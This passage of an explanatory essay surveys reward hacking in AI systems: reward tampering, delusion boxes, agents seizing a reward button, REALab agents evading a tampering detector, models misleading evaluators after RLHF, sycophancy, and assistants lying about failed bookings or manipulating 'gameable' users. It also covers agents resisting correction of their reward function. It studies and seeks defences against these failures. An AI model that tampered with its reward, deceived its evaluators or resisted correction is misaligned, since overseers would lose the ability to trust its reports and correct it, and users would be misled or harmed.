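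Stopping early is still useful because stopping too soon loses little of the possible gain. On the example curve with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, stopping at *d* = 3 gives 84% of the greatest possible gain. With best-of-n sampling, that takes about 22,000 answers per request instead of the 200 billion needed to reach the peak. The peak is hard to locate because the detector's score keeps rising past it. Engineers need an independent check, such as fresh ratings from people, and they have to stop when those ratings level off, even if the detector's score is still rising. Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend using a learned reward only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before anyone relies on it.

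Another defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. In the bell-curve example, averaging four detectors with independent errors cuts the variance of the error from 1 to 0.25. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers then has an average quality of 2.90 instead of 2.29. If half of the error variance is shared by all four detectors, the average quality is only 2.54.

Taking the lowest score in the group gives better protection against rare large errors. If two detectors each independently overrate one answer in 1,000, both will overrate the same answer only once in a million. Aouad and colleagues cite research showing that such groups can reduce overoptimisation, including a 2023 study in which Jacob Eisenstein and others found that they reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Reward models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If every detector in the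 group has learned that longer answers are better, they will all overrate the same rambling answer, and even the lowest score will be high.

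## Taking over the signal

Suppose the household robot's detector gave every recording exactly the score its designers intended. The robot could still go wrong, because it can produce the recordings that *D* scores. It could press the green button while the owner is out, hold a photograph of her smiling face in front of the camera, or change the score after *D* has computed it. These are examples of *tampering*, which means raising the score by interfering with the signal, the sensor or the detector instead of by behaving well.

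Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Reward function tampering changes the program that computes the reward. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. Input tampering gives the program false information without changing it. For example, a hypothetical self-driving car could exploit a fault in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have arrived. Freezing a detector prevents neither kind, because it only stops the engineers from updating *D*, which is still a file on a computer that the robot may be able to reach.

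### The delusion box

The theoretical argument starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and analysed in a 2005 book. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, which include its rewards. It gives a program of *L* bits the weight 2^(−*L*), so that simpler explanations count for more, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it as a precise model of a very capable reward maximiser. Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that agents of this general kind will alter their surroundings to get reward, whether or not they achieve what their designers wanted.

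In the same year, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out their argument. Let *P* be the agent's estimate of the probability that such a box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it would get without the box, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least *P*, because a working box gives a reward of 1 at every step. Not using it is worth at most *rP* + (1 − *P*). The agent is therefore certain to prefer the box once

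*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*).

A robot that averages 0.8 for honest housework would use the box once it was more than 83% sure the box existed. One that averages 0.99 would need to be 99% sure. Since a robot can become surer by exploring, being good at housework only delays its use of the box.

Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion about agents that pursue a goal defined by their observations, and about agents rewarded for predicting what they will observe next. Hibbard notes that these arguments look formal but aren't complete proofs. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent has some reason to keep its observations accurate if it also needs them to navigate. That reason disappears if the robot has one camera for navigation and another for watching the owner's face.

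### Approval or the number?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that has to infer its goal from its rewards. Suppose the owner presses green because the kitchen is clean. The robot could infer that it gets reward when she approves, or that it gets reward when the receiver registers a green press. Both explanations fit everything so far. No observation can refute the second, because the reward always matches what the receiver registered.

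A clever robot could test whether reward follows approval or depends only on the receiver by pressing the button itself. Suppose it starts out 99% confident that reward follows approval, in which case it thinks an unauthorised press has a 1% chance of bringing reward. If only the receiver matters, the press is certain to bring reward. If the press works, the odds in favour of approval fall from 99:1 to about even. After a second success, the robot is 99% confident that only the receiver matters, which gives it a reason to take control of the receiver.

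This conclusion assumes that the agent plans ahead in an environment it doesn't fully know, with a goal it has learned from data. It also assumes that the agent doesn't start with such a strong preference for the intended explanation that no test worth running could change its mind. The agent must also have a wide range of possible actions. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that this assumption fails for an AI restricted to a few simple actions, but that internet access could give it many complex ones. Finally, a sufficiently advanced agent must be likely to beat weaker opponents, in this case the people guarding the button, whenever winning is possible. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

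For today's systems, the premise most open to doubt is that the agent treats its goal as something it has to find out, because training can change a policy even if the policy contains no theory about where the reward comes from.

### An agent that wants the button pressed

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI systems that would learn as brains do, asks what would happen if someone made an agent care about a button on purpose. Byrnes (2025), in *Reward button alignment*, has in mind an agent with a model of the world and a *value function*, a learned estimate of how good a plan is that changes with each reward. The engineers connect its reward to a physical button on a wall. Byrnes calls this a terrible plan, but he expects people to be tempted by it and thinks it would work for a while. His recipe has five steps:

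1. Let the agent learn a lot about the world first.
2. Switch off its other motives, such as curiosity, or keep them much weaker than the button.
3. Let it see the button, for instance on a video feed.
4. Press the button a few times. Telling the agent about the button isn't enough, just as people get addicted to drugs by taking them and not by hearing about them.
5. Offer a press in return for a task, and always keep the promise.

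The button becomes a goal for the agent because the agent can see it being pressed in the video feed. A hand on the button is easy to recognise and comes immediately before every reward, so the agent quickly learns to credit it with the reward. Learning to credit something as abstract as being helpful would be much harder. A TAMER agent, by contrast, learns which of its own actions lead to presses but doesn't learn to value seeing one.

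Byrnes doesn't think the agent would need millions of presses. A person who has enjoyed one meal at a restaurant can work out how to book a table and which bus to catch without having practised either. He also distinguishes wanting the press from wanting the reward itself, just as a hungry person wants food rather than the reward signal that eating produces in the brain.

Such an agent could do valuable work. In Byrnes's example, its owner gives it $100,000 and promises to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. After withdrawing the money, he will wait a year before pressing it, while lawyers and accountants look for lawbreaking or other "funny business", which he alone defines. He needs no special skill at supervising AI, and the delay gives the police or the public time to discover hidden harm. The agent doesn't have to care about obeying the law or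 avoiding harm for its own sake, as long as it believes that misconduct would stop him from pressing the button.

The example assumes that the agent can't steal the button or manipulate its owner. Byrnes admits that this is rather implausible for a machine that can make a billion dollars on its own, and suggests that a smaller task, such as writing a successful app, could replace making the billion. Once theft is feasible, even an unlikely theft can be worth more to the agent than honest work. Suppose honest work has a 90% chance of earning one press each year, while a stolen button would yield a million presses. If the agent values every press equally, a theft with one chance in 100,000 of succeeding has an expected value of 10 presses, more than ten years of honest work.

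Byrnes can't say exactly what the agent would do after a successful theft, because it would be choosing among situations it had never experienced, and nobody can reliably predict how a learned value function will evaluate those. It might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it, or install more buttons connected to itself. It would probably want to get rid of most or all people, because any of them might interfere. He is much surer that its goals would conflict with people keeping any power over the button.

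### Secret reward tokens

Byrnes quotes at length an earlier proposal for making theft unattractive, from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's scheme, engineers generate a stock of tokens, which are secret numbers, before they build the AI, and design the AI to value receiving them. The AI can't make the tokens itself. The operators hand them out at a steady rate while the AI cooperates, and store the rest where they can be quickly destroyed if the AI tries to seize them.

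Bostrom also limits how much the AI can gain from collecting many tokens. The first token gives it 99% of all the utility it could ever have, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on, so a million tokens are worth hardly more than one. He says the AI would always cooperate if rebelling carried at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperating carried a risk of less than 1%.

If an AI that loses the next token gets no others, cooperating is worth more than rebelling, but the margin may be as small as 0.0001. Rebelling is worth at most 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, and cooperating is worth at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, even if no further tokens follow the next one.

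Bostrom himself points out that the AI may not trust its operators. They could change their minds, raise the standard, overlook good work or fall ill. If these risks add up to 3%, cooperating is worth at most 0.97, while a rebellion with a 2% risk is worth at least 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702, so the AI should rebel. He also objects that the scheme assumes the operators can tell whether the AI's work is in their interest. An owner can hand over a token for a tidy kitchen without noticing the broken glass in the cupboard, just as they could when pressing green.

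Byrnes adds that researchers now rarely talk about giving an AI a final goal, because they don't know how to install one. Engineers could probably train an AI to want tokens, much as they would train it to want the button pressed, but they couldn't count on it to value tokens according to Bostrom's exact formula. Byrnes thinks this setup would be only marginally better than a button on a wall, even if several people had to agree before releasing a token.

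### Do agents seek reward at all?

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes an agent's behaviour without necessarily becoming its aim. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to the tidying, so the robot may come to value tidying. If it does, and later finds the button unguarded, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so might change its values and lead it to stop tidying.

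Byrnes replies that both arguments are correct. Turner denies that trained agents inevitably want their reward button pressed, while Byrnes claims that engineers who followed his recipe could build one that does. They also have different learning algorithms in mind. Turner was probably thinking of methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world or explicit planning, and Byrnes of agents that plan and evaluate their plans.

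If so, engineers could try to get Turner's result by hiding the button. Byrnes describes a version in which they pause the AI whenever it sends an email, read the email, assign a score and then restart the AI with the reward already in place. The AI never sees anyone press a button, so sending a good email comes to feel satisfying. He still expects trouble, because the score depends on what the reader notices. As in the chipped glass example, the AI would learn to value seeming to do the task and to avoid getting caught.

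Some readers of Byrnes's essay doubted that even a visible button would become a stable goal. One pointed out that addicts often wish they didn't want the drug, and that an AI might similarly try to remove its desire. Byrnes answers that addicts have other desires that compete with the drug, and that his recipe removes those competing desires. An AI that tried other red buttons would get no reward and soon lose interest in them. This reply depends on Byrnes's assumption that the AI keeps learning after training. An AI that stopped learning could go on wanting the wrong buttons indefinitely.

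Turner's point is a good reason not to infer an agent's aim from its reward function alone. But tampering is still more of a risk than this point might suggest, because an agent that tampers by accident during training is rewarded for it, and training then strengthens tampering like any other rewarded behaviour.

### Feedback made of movable blocks

Most simulations can't show tampering, because the reward reaches the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes that protection by placing the agent in three-dimensional rooms where the feedback is the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can push, carry or throw.

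One block is the base, and the system positions the other to show the current value, measuring from where the base originally stood. If the agent pushes the base five units away from the other block, every later reading is five too high until something moves the base again. Moving the other block affects only the next reading.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained several agents in such a room. Small apples were worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever wrong by more than 10.

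| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward channel, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

The ordinary agent ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks. Its tampering rate varied by about 20 percentage points between training runs, but was high enough to leave little doubt that it had learned to tamper. The agent with a secure channel had a 6% rate because it moved blocks by accident, since it gained nothing by moving them.

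The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector, which is a risk for any frozen detector. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise tampering, and its results were almost perfect in a test on an ordinary agent, where it detected every episode in which tampering occurred. They then trained a new agent, subtracting points when the network detected tampering and ending the episode if it put the probability of tampering above 50%. The new agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the cut-off.

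The one-step approval agents, like TAMER agents, did not plan for later scores. They mostly collected apples, but they picked up the blocks if their route passed them. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to seek out the blocks, but it still has a reason to take them when they are within reach.

### Decoupled approval

One way to remove that reason is to have the robot describe each action to its owner and get a score before acting. A tampering action then can't affect its own score, because the score has already arrived. But the robot would have to wait for an answer before every action. *Decoupled approval* achieves something similar without the wait. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one of them, *a*, and asks for feedback on the other, *k*. It then updates its policy by

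*θ* ← *θ* + *α* × *d* × ∇ log π(*k* | *s*),

where *θ* stands for the policy's parameters, *α* for the step size, *d* for the feedback it reads, and π(*k* | *s*) for the probability of choosing *k* in situation *s*. An ordinary approval learner uses the same formula with *k* = *a*.

Suppose the robot can either tidy, which its owner scores 1, or press down on the receiver, which she scores 0 but which adds 10 to whatever reading comes next. It currently chooses each half the time. This is the average reading for each action:

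| Method | Tidying | Pressing the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Under ordinary approval, the false reading raises the score only for pressing the receiver. Under decoupled approval, the robot presses the receiver half the time regardless of which action it asks about, so the averages for both actions rise by 5 and tidying still averages 1 more than pressing.

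Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds generally when tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every possible action. The amount added depends on *a*, which the agent draws independently of *k*, so its average contribution to the update is

E[amount added] × E[∇ log π(*k* | *s*)].

The second factor is always zero, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 and raising one means lowering others. So on average, the agent learns exactly what it would have learned from honest feedback. The owner doesn't need to recognise or punish tampering, which is an advantage over the penalty that the agent in the experiment evaded.

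Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about equal amounts is strong. Some actions might raise only the feedback about themselves. Suppose pressing the receiver added 10 only to questions about pressing the receiver. If the robot pressed it half the time, the average reading for pressing would be 0.5 × 10 = 5, against 1 for tidying, and training would favour pressing. If the robot pressed it only 5% of the time, the average would be 0.5 and training would favour tidying. The researchers suspect that the method can still work if the probability of choosing such actions stays small enough at every step.

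Decoupled approval also relies on accurate judgements of actions that the agent doesn't take. In the experiment, a neural network trained with access to the true rewards supplied these judgements over roughly 100 million steps. An owner would have to imagine the result of each proposed action, and she couldn't answer nearly that many questions.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

A different approach changes how an agent evaluates its plans. An agent normally tries to maximise the rewards it will receive, which come from whatever detector is in place when they arrive. If *D*ₜ is the detector in place at time *t* and *x*ₜ is what the sensors record then, an agent planning at time *k* tries to maximise the sum of *D*ₜ(*x*ₜ). Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that instead maximise the sum of *D*ₖ(*x*ₜ), judging every future by their current detector.

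For example, the household robot could clean the kitchen or rewrite *D* so that every recording scores 1,000. An ordinary planner would choose the rewrite. The other kind of planner predicts that after a rewrite the owner will come home to dirty dishes, press red and probably frown, which scores −1.2 under the present formula. Cleaning the kitchen would lead to a green press and a probable smile, which scores 1.2, so the robot cleans the kitchen.

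Such an agent may also resist correction. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent walks past her. An ordinary agent changes its own reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. An agent that judges plans by its present function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

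They also describe a version that doesn't resist correction. It plans as if its present function would guide all its future actions, even though the user may change that function, so it has no reason to avoid her. After the correction, it collects diamonds. A robot that resists would defend a frozen detector, faults included, so a manufacturer who might need to repair the detector should prefer one that doesn't.

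These results depend on assumptions that could fail in practice. For both kinds of agent, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect it, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. Neither kind of agent has a reason to leave the camera alone, either. A photograph of a smiling face scores well under the present *D*, so a robot that never alters the program might still hold one up to the camera.

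### Scoring what the agent believes

Hibbard, whose 2001 plan relied on recognising happy faces, proposed a remedy for false inputs in 2012. In his *model-based utility functions*, the agent first builds a model of the world from its observations and actions, then computes its utility from the state of the world according to that model. Hibbard explains the idea with his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their actual state. A film of happy dogs wouldn't satisfy him, because he knows it is only a film.

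In symbols, the utility of a history *h* of actions and observations is

*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*),

where *q* is the learned model and *z* runs over the possible hidden states of the world. A robot of this kind that held up a smiling photograph would know why the camera showed a smile. The photograph wouldn't make it any more confident that its owner was pleased.

Hibbard tested the idea on paper with a tiny world whose state is a few yes-or-no variables. The agent scores 1 for correctly guessing a variable it can't see directly, and it can overwrite its own observations at any time. At each step there is a 1% chance that the world departs from its usual pattern. If the agent overwrites its observations, it misses these departures and its chance of guessing correctly gradually falls towards 50%, so it leaves its observations alone. In a perfectly predictable world, it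 would no longer have this reason to keep observing once it had learned the pattern.

The proof covers one example, and Hibbard says his approach won't work in every environment. The designer has to describe what matters before the agent has built its model, and some part of the model then has to match the description. It is easy to match "the variable you can't see" in a world of three variables, but matching "a happy person" in a model of the real world raises again Yudkowsky's problem of knowing which concept the machine has learned.

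Everitt and colleagues show that scoring beliefs is especially awkward for a fixed detector, because it has to read the agent's internal representation of them, and further learning can change that representation. One version of a robot's model might encode 90% confidence that the owner is pleased as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might encode the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A detector fixed to read the first version's encoding would then give its highest scores when the robot believed that the owner was displeased.

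## Misleading or changing the person who judges

A robot can also win undeserved approval by misleading the people who judge it, without touching the camera, the button or the detector. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects from people's judgements of its attempts. Instead, it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The evaluators saw the scene from one angle and sincerely approved. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues, which it could do only after someone had noticed the problem.

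The evaluators approved, but they were mistaken about what had happened. A more capable system might also change people so that they approve of things they would once have rejected. In both cases the person does approve, so an approval detector that gives a high score is correct, and a better detector wouldn't help.

### Scoring what the person believes

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what training does when the person sees only part of what happened. A blog post about the paper, with the same title, gives the robot hand as an earlier example of the problem.

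Let *s* be everything that happened, *G*(*s*) its true value to the person, and *o* what she observed. She can't score *s* directly, so she scores what she believes happened:

*G*_obs(*o*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) × *G*(*s*),

where *B*(*s* | *o*) is the probability she gives to *s* after observing *o*. A reward model trained on enough of her choices learns *G*_obs, and a policy trained on that reward model maximises how good its behaviour looks to her.

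Lang and colleagues call the amount by which *G*_obs exceeds *G* the overestimation error, and the amount by which it falls short the underestimation error. They then define two faults by comparing a policy with the one that is truly best for the person:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy looks better to her than the best policy does, and she overestimates it more.
- *Overjustification*: the policy is worse for her than the best policy, and she underestimates it less. It gives up some real value to make a good impression.

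Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

In their example, an AI assistant can install software for a user who sees only a log. A success prints a message, and a failure prints an error message unless the assistant adds an instruction that hides it. The installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 to the user, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −4 because she discovers it later, and not trying 0. If the log is empty, she thinks there is a 25% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried, so she values an empty log at 0.25 × (−4) = −1.

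| Policy | True value | Value as she sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2 | 2 |
| Hide errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5 |

Training an AI system on a person's judgements favours hiding errors from her, which is called deceptive inflation. If she believed an empty log meant a hidden failure more than half the time, showing errors would look better to her, and training would no longer favour hiding them.

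However, suspicion causes a problem with a second package, which prints an error when it fails and nothing when it succeeds. The assistant can switch on a detailed log that proves the installation worked, but she then has to read through it, which lowers the value of a success from 6 to 5. Suppose she thinks an empty log has a 20% chance of meaning success and an 80% chance of meaning that the assistant did nothing. An empty log is then worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 to her.

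| Policy | True value | Value as she sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2 | 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.4 |
| Detailed log | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1.2 |

Training now favours the detailed log, a problem called overjustification. A household robot might similarly call its owner into the kitchen to inspect every clean plate. Greater trust from the user doesn't solve this either. If she thought an empty log meant success half the time, she would value it at 3, and the assistant would learn to do nothing.

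Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two faults must appear whenever the policy that looks best and the policy that is best are different. The reason follows from the definitions, since on average

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

If a worse policy looks better than the best one, the person judging must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best one. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

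Engineers might be able to correct for what the person can't see if they knew exactly what she believes after each observation, since they could take this into account when they infer her values from her choices. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where ordinary training had gone wrong. It found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the hidden-error example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so engineers can't tell from the user's choices whether she values the two differently. The method also needs a description of her beliefs, which nobody has for a real person, although the researchers prove that small errors in the description do little harm in cases without this kind of ambiguity.

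### Evaluators who make more mistakes after training

The simulated user in these cases follows a formula, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training a system on a reward model of people's judgements.

They compared each of two language models before and after such training. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more when they were right.

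The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model made for this task and once with a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

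| Training reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became hardly any more accurate, but people approved of them more often. In the first row, the evaluators were right less than half the time after the model was trained. The last column covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so its figures aren't due to the trained model facing harder questions.

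The evaluators kept up their effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes after the training, so the result isn't due to a few gullible people. When the researchers trained the models on true correctness instead, the models improved, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

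Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence when it defended a wrong answer. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it made up statistics that an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The programming model began to write tangled code that people couldn't check by reading, so they relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. Before training, the model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to spot.

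The programming result is less surprising, because the reward depended only on passing easy tests. The result with the general reward model is more worrying, because that model was built from a widely used source of human preferences. The evaluators worked under time limits and would presumably have caught more errors with a whole afternoon, but companies also collect most of their feedback from people in a hurry. The models were small by current standards, and the experiment doesn't establish how large the effect would be in a system trained today.

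Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs automatically, with a classifier based on a model's internal activity, but it did little better than chance. A similar classifier had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

### Agreeing with the user

People can also prefer an answer because it agrees with them, which rewards sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or endorsing their mistakes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. One of these, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

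To see whether human judgements encouraged this, they examined 15,000 pairs of answers from the data behind Anthropic's assistants. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and a statistical model used these comparisons to predict which answer people had chosen. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. People also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

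Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that is preferred 56% of the time instead of 50% has a lead of ln(0.56/0.44) ≈ 0.24 points. Although this lead is small, a policy can gain it in every conversation where agreeing with the user doesn't otherwise lower its reward, including conversations where the user is wrong and the reward model doesn't detect the error.

Sharma and colleagues tested that situation with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they generated 4,096 answers that endorsed it and used a reward model to pick the most persuasive. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored them lower than a correction that explained the user's mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored them higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who couldn't look anything up, also usually chose the explained correction,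 but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to other people's supposed beliefs, and someone who actually holds the misconception might be harder to persuade.

The evidence that approval causes sycophancy is mixed. Picking the best of up to 32 answers with the same reward model made some kinds of sycophancy rarer, and the assistant was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, help to explain these results. They tested 13 versions of open models, from raw models trained only to predict text to released assistants, and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One kind, giving up a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from the raw models and present in every version with further training. When the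 user's objection named an alternative, most of these further-trained versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

That suggests that the cause lies in the later stages of training, but those stages include both imitating example conversations and learning from preferences, and either could teach a model to back down.

Newer assistants are still sycophantic. SycEval, a Stanford benchmark from 2025, reported an overall sycophancy rate of 58% for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on mathematical and medical questions. Developers can reduce the problem, and Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. But these figures are hard to compare because researchers count different things as sycophancy. SycEval includes cases where a user's pressure moves the model to the right answer, which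 most users would welcome.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature. They object that none of this research examines how people perceive the answers, even though sycophancy is about the effect on a person. Their objection seems right for tone and praise, where only the user can say whether a compliment felt insincere. It matters less when a model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, because that error doesn't depend on how the user perceives it.

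### Finding the users who reward manipulation

A model usually has no information about a paid evaluator, so it can only learn tricks that work on evaluators in general, but users tell it about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when training rewards a model for exploiting that information.

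Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, users asked the assistant to book something and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Lang and colleagues call this kind of behaviour deceptive inflation. In another setting, users in therapy-like conversations wanted permission to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the assistant learned to encourage them. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

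Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for telling them to take drugs, so the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that they would give good ratings to harmful encouragement. These users had different background descriptions from the rest. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

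A calculation shows why the rarity of gameable users gives so little protection. Suppose ordinary users score good advice 0.8 and harmful encouragement 0, while gameable users score good advice 0.2 and harmful encouragement 1.

| Policy | Average score with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.788 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.020 |
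| Encouragement for gameable users only | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.804 |

The third policy scores highest. Its average score is only 0.016 above the first policy's, a difference a company could easily overlook, but in the conversations where the two policies differ, the score rises from 0.2 to 1. If the model can tell the two groups apart, training strongly rewards it for changing its behaviour towards one group but not the other.

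Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding conventional safety data to the training, even when it made up 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the test scores, so a developer relying on those tests would have been falsely reassured.

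Using a second language model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped more, often reducing the harm. But in the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter was worse at identifying this as harmful.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers instructed some of them to reward bad advice. The results therefore show what training can do if a few users reward bad advice, but not how many real users do. It seems very likely that any product with millions of users has some. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is at least consistent with Williams and colleagues' milder results, although that model flattered people in general.

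### Changing what people want

In another simulated setting, a user asked for advice about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If she went ahead, she enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead. The researchers admit that the set-up is unrealistic. The important difference from the other settings is that the assistant raised its later scores by changing what the user did and how she felt.

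Bill Hibbard planned machines that value human happiness, and by 2008 he had refined the target to "long-term life satisfaction", which the machine would learn to recognise. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admits that such a machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He came to see this as the real flaw in his plan, and he calls the dispute about smiley faces "moot" because he has now conceded this other error.

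The two errors are independent, though. A machine with a perfect concept of satisfaction would have no use for smiley faces, but it would still have a reason to change people. Suppose an owner wants ten things and has six of them, and her satisfaction is the share of the things she wants that she has. A robot can bring her the other four or get her to stop wanting them. Either way she ends up fully and sincerely satisfied, and the second way may take much less work.

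The crudest way to change the person who judges is with drugs. In 2006 Robin Lee Powell, a member of the mailing list where Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued, objected that Hibbard's machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that the machine should go by long-term life satisfaction, not immediate pleasure, and Powell said it could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead. In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) replied that most people wouldn't recognise a life with the pleasure centres permanently switched on as one of long-term satisfaction. He said they associate such satisfaction with an active social life, love, meaningful work and intelligent conversation, and that the machine would share their understanding.

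Hibbard's reply is good as long as unaltered people decide what satisfaction looks like. But in the same email he says that the machine should keep relearning this from people as they evolve. If the machine has drugged everybody, it will relearn what satisfaction looks like from drugged people, who may sincerely say that their lives have never been better. A frozen recogniser would avoid that loop, but it would still accept as satisfied people whom the machine had altered to be sociable, busy and easily pleased.

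Conversation alone can change people. In 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Washington modelled a perfectly rational user talking to a sycophantic assistant, and found that even she could drift into delusional beliefs. Neither warning her in advance nor preventing the assistant from making things up eliminated the effect.

### Asking people as they are now

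If the trouble is that the machine can influence its future judges, one remedy is to let only present people judge. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book he first released in 2014, works this out in a scheme with four steps:

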